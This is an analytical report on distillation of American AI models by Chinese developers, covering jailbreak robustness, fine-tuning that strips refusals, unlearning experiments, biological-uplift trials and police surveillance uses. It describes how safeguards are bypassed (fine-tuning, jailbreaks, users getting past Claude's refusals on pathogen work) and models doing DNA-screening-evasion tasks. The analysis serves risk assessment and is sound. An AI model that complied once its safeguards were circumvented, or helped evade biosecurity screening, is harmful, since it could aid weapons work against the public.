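A closed model's refusals can also be fragile if the company lets customers retrain it. *Illusory Safety* tested DeepSeek R1 and the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allowed customers to fine-tune in early 2025. After fine-tuning, all of them complied with most harmful requests, including ones about terrorism and cyberattacks. The American companies could respond by screening the training data or closing the fine-tuning service, but DeepSeek could do neither for R1 because it had already published the model's weights.

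### American models vary too

Open weights alone may not explain weak refusals, because American open-weight models seem to vary widely. On RefusalBench, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a strict refusal rate of 0%, about the same as the 1% for DeepSeek V3.2. OpenAI's gpt-oss seems to be much stronger. It was one of the four American models in CAISI's 2025 comparison, and according to TechRepublic those models answered no more than 12% of harmful requests under a jailbreak. The published summaries don't give a separate rate for gpt-oss, so this only suggests that an open-weight model can resist jailbreak prompts well, though users could still retrain it to comply.

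Closed American models differ from one another just as much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's July 2026 test of four of them under identical conditions. The estimated cost to an attacker of finding a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

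An older test found the same spread among models. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and Baswa, 2025) tested ten commercial models with 200 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time with Claude Opus 4 and 96% with Mistral Small, a French model.

These results weaken the assumption that every American teacher model has strong safeguards for a student model to lose. The September advisory lists Gemini and Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled. A Chinese student model's safeguards would be much closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also has weak protection against jailbreaks, which nobody attributes to distillation.

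None of the tests of Chinese models can separate the effect of distillation from the developer's own priorities. A tester who sees only the finished model doesn't know how well it refused dangerous requests before it learned from Claude or GPT, or how much safety training came afterwards. Based on laboratory experiments, distillation probably weakens refusals at first. A modest amount of safety training afterwards could then produce the pattern FAR.AI found, where the model refuses plain requests but complies under pressure. But the same amount of safety training could also produce that pattern in a model trained without distillation.

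Some details suggest that developers' priorities help explain how their models respond to dangerous requests. DeepSeek could check V4 Pro against a published jailbreak for its predecessor without knowing anything about distillation. Z.AI, one of the companies accused in the September advisory, made the Chinese model that held up best in CAISI's tests. If copying alone determined how models respond, the accused companies' models shouldn't differ this much, though nobody outside the companies knows how much each one relied on copied data.

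### What the Chinese developers do themselves

Several Chinese companies reduced their models' hacking abilities in autumn 2026. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson write that Tencent did so with Hy4 before releasing it in November and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent isn't among the companies accused in the September advisory. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August.

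These steps followed signs of real misuse and of government concern. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI hacking tools.

Moonshot has given the clearest account of its method. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The restricted model failed twice as often, but still scored higher than its predecessor.

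This kind of protection has an advantage for open-weight models because it takes a user more effort to teach a model a missing skill than to train away a refusal. Moonshot would have to keep the same material out of any replies it collected from other companies' models, or its own model could learn the material from those replies.

Removing the data still had only a limited effect. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot's model came within a few points of Claude Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark even with the data removed. FAR.AI also got harmful help with cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the missing data didn't stop the model from trying to help. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such data is a good balance of cost and effect but "not perfect".

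Alibaba chose a different protection by withholding the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, which lets it control how people use the full version. It may also have had commercial reasons, since it is easier to charge for a model that nobody can download. The House committee believes that Chinese developers have begun to make money from the users they attracted with free models.

All of these measures concern hacking. The published accounts of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro mention no removal of dangerous biological material. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' biological ability would "soon" be enough to do harm. So far, the protection against biological misuse that outsiders have observed in these models is mostly refusal. Refusal works on plain requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it fails against FAR.AI's jailbreak, and a user with the weights can remove it.

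Outsiders also know little about the companies' own safety testing. Z.AI published no results on safeguards for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal tests. DeepSeek, however, recently commissioned the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation that designed and ran the tests. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Z.AI, by contrast, has taken down its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and now says that future findings will appear in state databases.

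## Could a distilled model help someone make a biological weapon?

A distilled model could help, mainly with planning and computer work. The accused developers' newest models outscore human experts on written virology tests, but most of their knowledge of viruses probably came from their own training text rather than from distilling an American model. In trials, language models have helped novices a great deal with written biology questions but have made little measurable difference to whether they finish difficult laboratory work.

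### The stages and the people

Someone who wants to start an outbreak has to plan the attack, acquire materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the agent. A model can help most directly with planning, which produces text or data. In the laboratory, it can suggest why an experiment failed, but the user still has to do the work by hand.

Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a Guardian report, distinguishes people without scientific training from organisations and states that already have laboratories and specialists. A chatbot could gather scattered technical knowledge for an untrained person and suggest solutions to problems along the way. That person would most likely try to use an existing pathogen or toxin. In the near term, the experts in the report are more worried about organisations that already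 have the resources. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, says that AI amplifies these organisations' expertise but does not remove the need for it.

Between these groups are people with some training, such as biology graduates who can work in a laboratory but know little about dangerous pathogens. Missing safeguards probably matter most for them, because they may need only the specialised advice that a well-guarded model would withhold. A novice needs much more than advice, and a state can employ virologists or train the refusals out of any model it controls.

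Some experts think a different kind of AI poses the larger danger. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to a Greek account on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. The analysis presents models trained directly on DNA and other biological data as the greater concern. Some of these can already design viruses that don't exist in nature. Training on Claude's text would not give a developer a model of that kind.

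### What can pass through a teacher that refuses?

A student model could get dangerous biological knowledge from the teacher's direct answers to dangerous questions, from general scientific reasoning in harmless exchanges, or from the text in its own pre-training.

Providers have the most control over direct answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks, and that an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers them instead. A distiller who sends Fable a blocked task therefore collects an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version.

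Anthropic has been narrowing these filters because they also stop legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 then produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Distillers can now collect more ordinary biology from Anthropic's best public model, but they should still have to get past the filters to collect the answers most relevant to building a weapon.

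It was easier to get answers about biology from teacher models in 2025, when several of the alleged campaigns were under way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to Claude, GPT and Gemini models from that period. Of those who used the models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Some may have met refusals without mentioning them, so this doesn't show that the models answered everything. Still, a developer that wanted answers about virology in 2025 could probably have collected many.

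None of the disclosures shows a developer trying to build a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the reported campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. A large distillation dataset could include some biology questions by chance, particularly among general science prompts, but relying on these would be a poor way to build expertise in a specialised field.

Harmless exchanges are much harder to block. The Frontier Model Forum lists mathematical and scientific reasoning among the common targets of adversarial distillation, and says that transferring this reasoning could affect scientific fields relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A student model that reasons better could make better use of facts it already has, but it would still lack facts that never appeared in its training data. This fits DeepSeek's results, in which R1's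 mathematical ability transferred to small student models much more completely than its scientific ability did.

Skill at coding and tool use may also carry over into biology. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents, sets multi-step problems that require both biological and software expertise, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. A student model that learned from Claude how to plan a long task, write code and correct its own errors could do better on such problems even if its developer never asked Claude about biology. This is the most plausible connection between the disclosed campaigns and biological ability. The size of any effect is unknown, because a test score doesn't show where a model learned to use its tools.

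The student's own pre-training text is probably the largest source. Scientific journals and textbooks contain much virology, and a developer that trains on a broad collection of scientific text will include much of it unless it takes care not to. Reflection AI, an American company, is not among those accused of distillation attacks. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it filtered Beam's pre-training text for material such as personal data and sexual content, but left filters for specific harms to future models. Beam did as well as the best Chinese models on a test about dangerous human pathogens. A developer can evidently reach that level without a distillation campaign against Claude, though Beam may also have learned something from text that other models wrote.

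### A student with no other source

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), the student model could learn only from its teacher. The researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then suppressed its Korean with unlearning, which trains a model to do badly on chosen material. The suppression was shallow, and a little more training on Korean quickly restored the ability.

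They then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's outputs. The new model learned English, but when the researchers later trained it on Korean, it improved much more slowly than the suppressed model had, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They got similar results in arithmetic, where they kept addition and subtraction but suppressed multiplication and division. The new models had learned to copy the suppressed models' behavior without acquiring the knowledge that no longer appeared in it.

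In another experiment, which is closer to a distillation attack, Lee and colleagues trained a model that had already learned the unwanted material to imitate one that had never been trained on it. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but the first model still relearned the material quickly, so the imitation had hidden its knowledge without removing it.

The accused developers pre-train their own models, so their students start with whatever biology was in the pre-training text. Judging by these experiments, distillation from a teacher whose outputs never contain dangerous knowledge would add little of it, but would not erase what the student already had.

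Claude also differs from the teachers in these experiments. It declines to answer, but still has the knowledge and can draw on it in answers that its filters classify as harmless. Lee and colleagues also trained their students on the teacher's probabilities, which distillation attackers usually don't get. They did test hazardous biology, using a benchmark of weapons-related questions, but the student in that test was a partly damaged copy of the teacher, not a fresh model. It too became slower to relearn the material, though its score on a test of general knowledge fell by about five points.

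### What the accused developers' models know

Reflection AI evaluated thirteen open-weight models, including several from the accused developers, on tests written by SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. The results are much more recent than the DeepSeek R1 score in CNAS's report.

| Test | Subject | Human experts | Best accused developer's model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% |
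| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of weapons concern | 31% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) | 61% |

All the tests except World-Class Biology use questions with four to ten statements, any number of which may be true. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so scores above 50% reflect real knowledge. The human scores are low partly because the questions are very specialised, even though the experts who took the molecular biology and pathogen tests answered questions matched to their own fields.

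All thirteen models beat the experts on the pathogen test, and the lowest score was 48.3%. The thirteen include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the ability is not limited to models from companies accused of distillation. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored 60%.

Several of the models could also do biological tasks on a computer. Reflection AI tested them on two parts of *ABC-Bench*, each with only ten DNA sequences. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in every scored attempt at a design task. Kimi K3 had the best average score, 46.2%, on a harder task about getting sequences past the screening of DNA orders. Nobody ordered any DNA or tested a design in a laboratory, so success on either task shows only that a model can do the computer work.

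In Reflection AI's comparison, no model from the accused developers refused more than 35.9% of the high-risk biology requests, so refusals would often not be an obstacle. But a model that answers these requests competently gives uplift only if it lets a person do more than they could with the internet and other ordinary sources.

### Novices answering written questions

Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had several frontier models from mid-2025. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did coding and agentic tasks, each in only one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

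| Test | Internet only | With AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| DNA design task from *ABC-Bench* | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |

Overall, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. The effect is large by either measure. On both tests in the table with expert scores, the novices with AI did better than the experts.

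The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. Some novices ignored good advice, and some were confused when the models disagreed. A novice with an expert model is therefore not equivalent to an expert, even on a written test.

In one long virology task, people with AI did no better than people without it, scoring 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main published paper on the subject. They suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. The result is uncertain, since the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, it suggests that some uplift comes from finding public information faster, and that a person who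 already has the right document gains less from AI.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial produced a much weaker result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use frontier models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in summer 2025. They received safety training but no technical instruction.

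Participants worked on five separate tasks that together resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a non-dangerous virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The trial's main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks.

Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

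Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting many more people to finish, 18.8% of those without AI and 40.4% of those with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an article by Active Site, which ran the trial, says the data suggest with some confidence that the models had no large effect, but that a precise figure would require a bigger sample.

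The AI group did better on finer measures. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of that group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

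The models ran without their companies' safety filters, so the trial is a fair approximation of what a novice could do with an open-weight model of mid-2025 ability, except that the models may still have refused some requests. But the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

The result may not apply to newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation. They looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right materials by analysing data on a computer, then use them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 finished the task, so most seemed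 to have failed for lack of practical skill.

Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a correct combination and a suitable method in their last attempt. Counting only those 29 raises the apparent success rate for the practical part from 21% to 41%. The higher figure may overstate the participants' ability, because those who chose correctly on the computer may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, bad advice from the models accounts for some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a repeat of the trial with newer models to find more uplift.

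### A trial with one of the accused developers' models

Reflection AI has run one of the few trials involving a model from an accused developer. Twenty people with no scientific education or postgraduate study had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten could use only Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the other ten only an early version of Beam. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

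The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but most people in both groups scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the group's total, so the difference between the averages depends almost entirely on that person.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it compared the two models with each other and had no group using the internet alone. Ten users are also too few to rule out a dangerous exception. A median of zero is reassuring about the typical novice, but an attack requires only one person who gets much further than the rest. The Kimi user who scored 56 may have had unusual aptitude or asked better questions, and a larger trial would show how often novices score that high.

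Reflection AI also had an interest in the result, which it used to support its decision to publish Beam's weights. It acknowledges the small sample and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### How high scores and weak laboratory results fit together

Written tests measure what a model can answer when an expert asks. Experts use the right terms, include the relevant details and notice a bad answer. A novice in a laboratory may not know which details matter and can spend weeks following a wrong answer that the model stated confidently. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants became less confident that the models were useful as the trial went on, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like better than text can.

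The chances of success at each stage also multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan, a 30% chance of then getting the materials, and a 10% chance of then succeeding in the laboratory. The chance of doing all three is 0.6%. A model that raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, and changes nothing else, raises the overall chance to 2.4%.

That is an enormous improvement in written test scores and a fourfold increase in overall success. Yet a trial with 76 people in each group would produce, on average, only about two successes with AI and fewer than one without it, so it could easily miss the effect. In 10,000 attempts, the same improvement would mean 240 successes instead of 60. A weak result in a small trial therefore doesn't show that the uplift is harmless, although the other stages still give a lot of protection in this example.

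Researchers disagree about how long that protection will last. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who write for SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity experts rely too much on attackers' lack of practical experience, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument, since novices found cell culture easier than the trial's designers had expected. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three central tasks, even though they were given a laboratory, materials and eight weeks.

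Automation could remove some of the manual work. *ABC-Bench* describes a laboratory test in which an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions that a robot used to join pieces of DNA. An attacker would still need access to such a robot, which few people have. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work, and that how much it helps may depend on what the user already knows.

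### People with training

Trials with novices are weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist work with an unfamiliar pathogen. Anthropic has tested this kind of use with teams of experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic's safety report. In one exercise, the teams worked on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible to complete in the 16 hours available without the model.

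Graders estimated that the expert teams' reports would take 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for the reports that teams produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But they never rated a report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging whether an idea was new or which technical details mattered.

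These results concern one of the strongest models available, so a weaker student model would presumably help experts less. They also concern new designs, and a trained person who wanted to reproduce a known pathogen would depend less on the scientific judgment that Mythos 5.2 lacked.

### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic uses two thresholds that match this difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines the lower one, CB-1, as the point where a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic had revised its threshold for new weapons a month earlier, in its *Risk Report* (2026).

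Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision, but complains that the company hasn't said what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

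Reflection AI instead compares Beam's biological risk with that of similar open-weight models already available. It rates the risk "Limited", meaning that Beam causes no material increase in danger over those models. A model could earn that rating even if it met Anthropic's CB-1 definition, as long as others like it were already public. Several of the models that Reflection AI compared with Beam come from the accused developers. If those developers publish capable models with weak safeguards, they also make it easier for the next company to claim that its own release is no more dangerous than what is already available.

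Anthropic's thresholds concern what a model can do, while Reflection AI's rating concerns what releasing one more model would change, so both can be right about the same model. Anthropic's approach is more useful for deciding whether a student model is dangerous.

### What a student at the lower threshold would mean

The September advisory and the companies' disclosures don't rate any Chinese model against Anthropic's thresholds, but the written tests give a rough comparison. Frontier models from mid-2025 averaged 41.1% on the pathogen test in Zhang and colleagues' study, and the best of them scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test. In Reflection AI's later tests, Kimi K3 scored 60% on the pathogen test and 59.3% on the molecular biology test. The versions of the tests may differ, but Kimi K3 has probably overtaken those models on written tests of biological knowledge.

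According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic put one of the mid-2025 models, Claude Opus 4, under a stricter safety standard partly because its trials had found notable uplift for people planning to acquire biological weapons. The accused developers' best models have therefore probably passed the level of knowledge at which Anthropic decided ordinary safeguards were no longer enough.

This does not show that Kimi K3 has reached CB-1, because that threshold concerns help to a person and the trial with Kimi K3 was too small to measure it. But if a student model reached CB-1 without effective safeguards, anyone able to run or rent it could get help that Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations. People with basic technical training would be most likely to benefit, because they could use better advice and recognise some of the mistakes. They would still need materials, equipment and successful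 laboratory work, and the evidence so far suggests that most attempts would fail.

A student model at CB-2 would be much more serious, because it would supply the expertise that now limits the creation of new weapons. A well-equipped organisation could already have everything else it needed. Anthropic doesn't think its best released model has reached that level, so there is no good reason to think a distilled copy of a weaker Claude has.

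### Reported plots and attempts

None of the accounts below of publicly reported cases names a distilled model. The clearest alleged plot was in India, where police in 2025 investigated a doctor and others suspected of planning to make ricin, a deadly toxin. Digi24 reports that the suspects had used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information. It does not identify the models, and it is unclear whether their answers helped.

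In September 2026, Anthropic described five other cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some got around the restrictions after Claude first refused. One group planned experiments on a highly dangerous bird flu virus, although legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics. According to enikos.gr, some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories. The cases are evidence that skilled users want AI's help with pathogens, but they aren't evidence that a copied model provided it, because these researchers were using Claude itself with its safeguards in place.

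There is even less public evidence for the concern that China's own government is using AI to develop biological weapons. The Washington Times (2026), reporting on CNAS's *Red Lines*, says AI is fuelling this concern but names no programme, laboratory or model. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, which is a more remote danger than a person using a chatbot.

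The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance about open-weight models. Anthropic found its five cases because it could examine requests sent through its own service. If the same researchers had run Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 on their own machines, no AI company would have seen their requests.

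## Are distilled models used for surveillance, and would safeguards have prevented it?

Chinese state bodies use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the companies accused of distillation attacks. But most of the documented police uses are pilots or office work, and nobody has publicly shown that a working surveillance system relies on an ability taken from an American model through a distillation attack. Better safeguards in the distilled models would probably have prevented little. Monitoring people online is largely ordinary text analysis, which even models with strong safeguards do on request, and a state that runs a model on its own machines can ignore the developer's rules.

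### What language models add to cameras and databases

China's police had a large surveillance system before language models were useful to them. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes a nationwide project to link surveillance equipment with personal information in public records. By 2017, China's security chief was briefing the party's top leaders on using AI to predict threats to social order. The blogger netaskari writes in *Smart policing with Chinese characters* that a "smart policing" programme began the same year and pushed provincial police to digitise and combine their separate datasets.

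These systems collect far more text than officers can read. Camera systems can recognise faces and databases can return every record with a given identity number, but much of what police hold is ordinary writing, such as messages, complaints and interview notes. Older software could do little with this writing beyond searching for keywords.

Chinese internet users have long avoided keyword filters by using code words, such as "May 35th" for 4 June, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. An officer can ask a language model to pick out posts that encourage people to gather, instead of listing keywords. The model can recognise many of these posts even if they contain no suspicious words or are in a language the officer doesn't know.

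A language model can also link records that describe the same person differently. One complaint might mention "the teacher in Building 4", while a police file gives a name, a job and an address. The model can turn both into the same fields, which ordinary database software can then match. The model can also summarise the combined file, suggest whether the person needs attention and draft a report for a superior. Specialised programs could already do some of these tasks, but one general model can do all of them from written instructions, so a local police station needs fewer engineers.

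*The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that the Chinese Communist Party is using language models and other AI systems to automate censorship, enhance surveillance and suppress dissent early. ASPI bases this on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and its own tests of models.

### Police use of DeepSeek and Qwen

A system that police already run is the best evidence that a model has reached a harmful use. A research paper or patent shows that somebody wants such a system and may have built a prototype. A business tie between an AI company and the state shows only that the company's models could end up in such a system.

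Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, is the most detailed account of police use of models from a developer accused of distillation. It describes pilots in which police use DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers in the field. It also says police are building DeepSeek into video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds in real time. DeepSeek's main models at the time, V3 and R1, accepted only text, so such a system would need another model to process the video.

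Jamestown adds that most of these applications are still pilots. Local police still depend heavily on manpower and mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks. Jamestown's only source for this passage is a 2024 book published before R1's release, which can support the point about manpower but not the one about DeepSeek. The police articles in Jamestown's notes are also poor evidence of actual use. Judging by their titles, several discuss what DeepSeek could do for policing, and one makes a theoretical case for it.

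The study therefore supports only the conclusion that Chinese police are trying DeepSeek out and using it for paperwork. CNAS makes the stronger claim that the party's security apparatus has adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for mass surveillance. Help with paperwork isn't harmless when police pursue dissidents, because it gives officers more time to do so, but it is far from mass surveillance.

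OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the banning of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports about "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to one report, 300 people worked on these operations in the user's province. According to another, teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in images. The reports described AI being used for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing posts.

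OpenAI could not confirm which models the teams used, although it matched several of the user's other claims to real activity online. The user had no obvious reason to invent the names of models in an internal report, but may have exaggerated the teams' progress to please superiors. The word "experimented" also suggests a trial rather than a finished system.

SCSP's October 2026 report similarly says that DeepSeek and Qwen models have documented state use and research. It says the known government integrations are concentrated in 2025 and 2026.

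### Uneven adoption and false alarms

RAND's *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus* (2026) examines the whole security system rather than one company's models. It draws on Chinese-language planning documents and professional journals from the police, the Ministry of State Security and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. These sources describe platforms that detect corruption, monitor "sensitive" people and their networks, and give earlier warning of unrest.

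RAND found that adoption is uneven. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has built the most extensive systems, including profiling of the whole population. Other agencies have narrower tools for their own work. Profiling a whole population is much more serious than drafting reports, but RAND's summary doesn't connect it to DeepSeek, Qwen or any other language model. Some of the profiling may run on the databases and older prediction software that the police had been developing since 2017.

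RAND also expects the systems to produce more false positives, or people flagged who pose no threat, because they are meant to let police act before anything has happened. In an invented example, police monitor a million people, 100 of whom are planning a protest. A system that flags 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99% of the people it flags are not planning a protest. To act earlier, police must rely on weaker signs, and if that raises the error rate to 5%, the number of false alerts rises to almost 50,000.

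A more capable language model might reduce these errors, which is one way ability copied from an American model could matter. A better model could also lead police to trust the alerts more and monitor more people. An inaccurate system is still dangerous to the people it flags by mistake, who may have to answer questions about a protest they had never heard of.

RAND also finds that local officials have strong incentives to manipulate the data they send upwards, and that a central platform creates a single point of failure. A language model could make the manipulation harder to notice by turning a falsified local report into a fluent and convincing summary.

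### Research papers and patents

Proposals far outnumber confirmed systems. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that alerts police as soon as an incident begins to develop. If the system misses one, it reviews video and sound recordings to improve its detection. Over the previous year, state and private institutions had proposed many variations, which would feed data from street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media and social services into AI models to help predict where trouble will occur.

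In July 2026, the Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers, looking specifically for distillation. At about the same time, Reuters published a review of more than 80 papers and patents, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The two reviews are not independent, because Sunny Cheung, who wrote Jamestown's, had analysed over 60 of the papers Reuters used. Reuters says it verified the literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

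Most of the public-security research that Jamestown reviewed appears to have used Chinese models as teachers, not American ones. This is Jamestown's most important finding about surveillance, and it weakens the case against distillation attacks.

Jamestown's main example comes from the smart-city institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company. Engineers there distilled large security models into smaller ones that can run on the processors inside street cameras and identify individual faces in a crowd in poor light. Cameras that run their own models don't have to send all their video to a data centre, so it is easier to use many of them. This is ordinary distillation, and Jamestown doesn't report that the teacher models were American. It also doesn't say how many cameras, if any, use the smaller models, or where they are.

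The clearest example with an American teacher model comes from the North University of China, which grew out of the country's weapons industry. Researchers there used Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to write training data for a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Jamestown says they proposed it for social media monitoring and content moderation. Once trained, such a classifier can label real posts on local machines without Claude.

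This is the closest published case to the surveillance claim, because an American model's outputs helped train a tool whose developers wanted to use it for monitoring. But the work is a research proposal, and neither Jamestown nor Reuters reports that any agency adopted it. It also seems too small to count as a distillation attack in the usual sense, although Anthropic doesn't provide commercial access to Claude in China.

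Jamestown's references for this part of the article are unreliable. Three of them seem to be mixed up, and the one cited for the classifier has a title about attacks on military command systems. Reuters separately described the classifier, so the finding itself is better supported.

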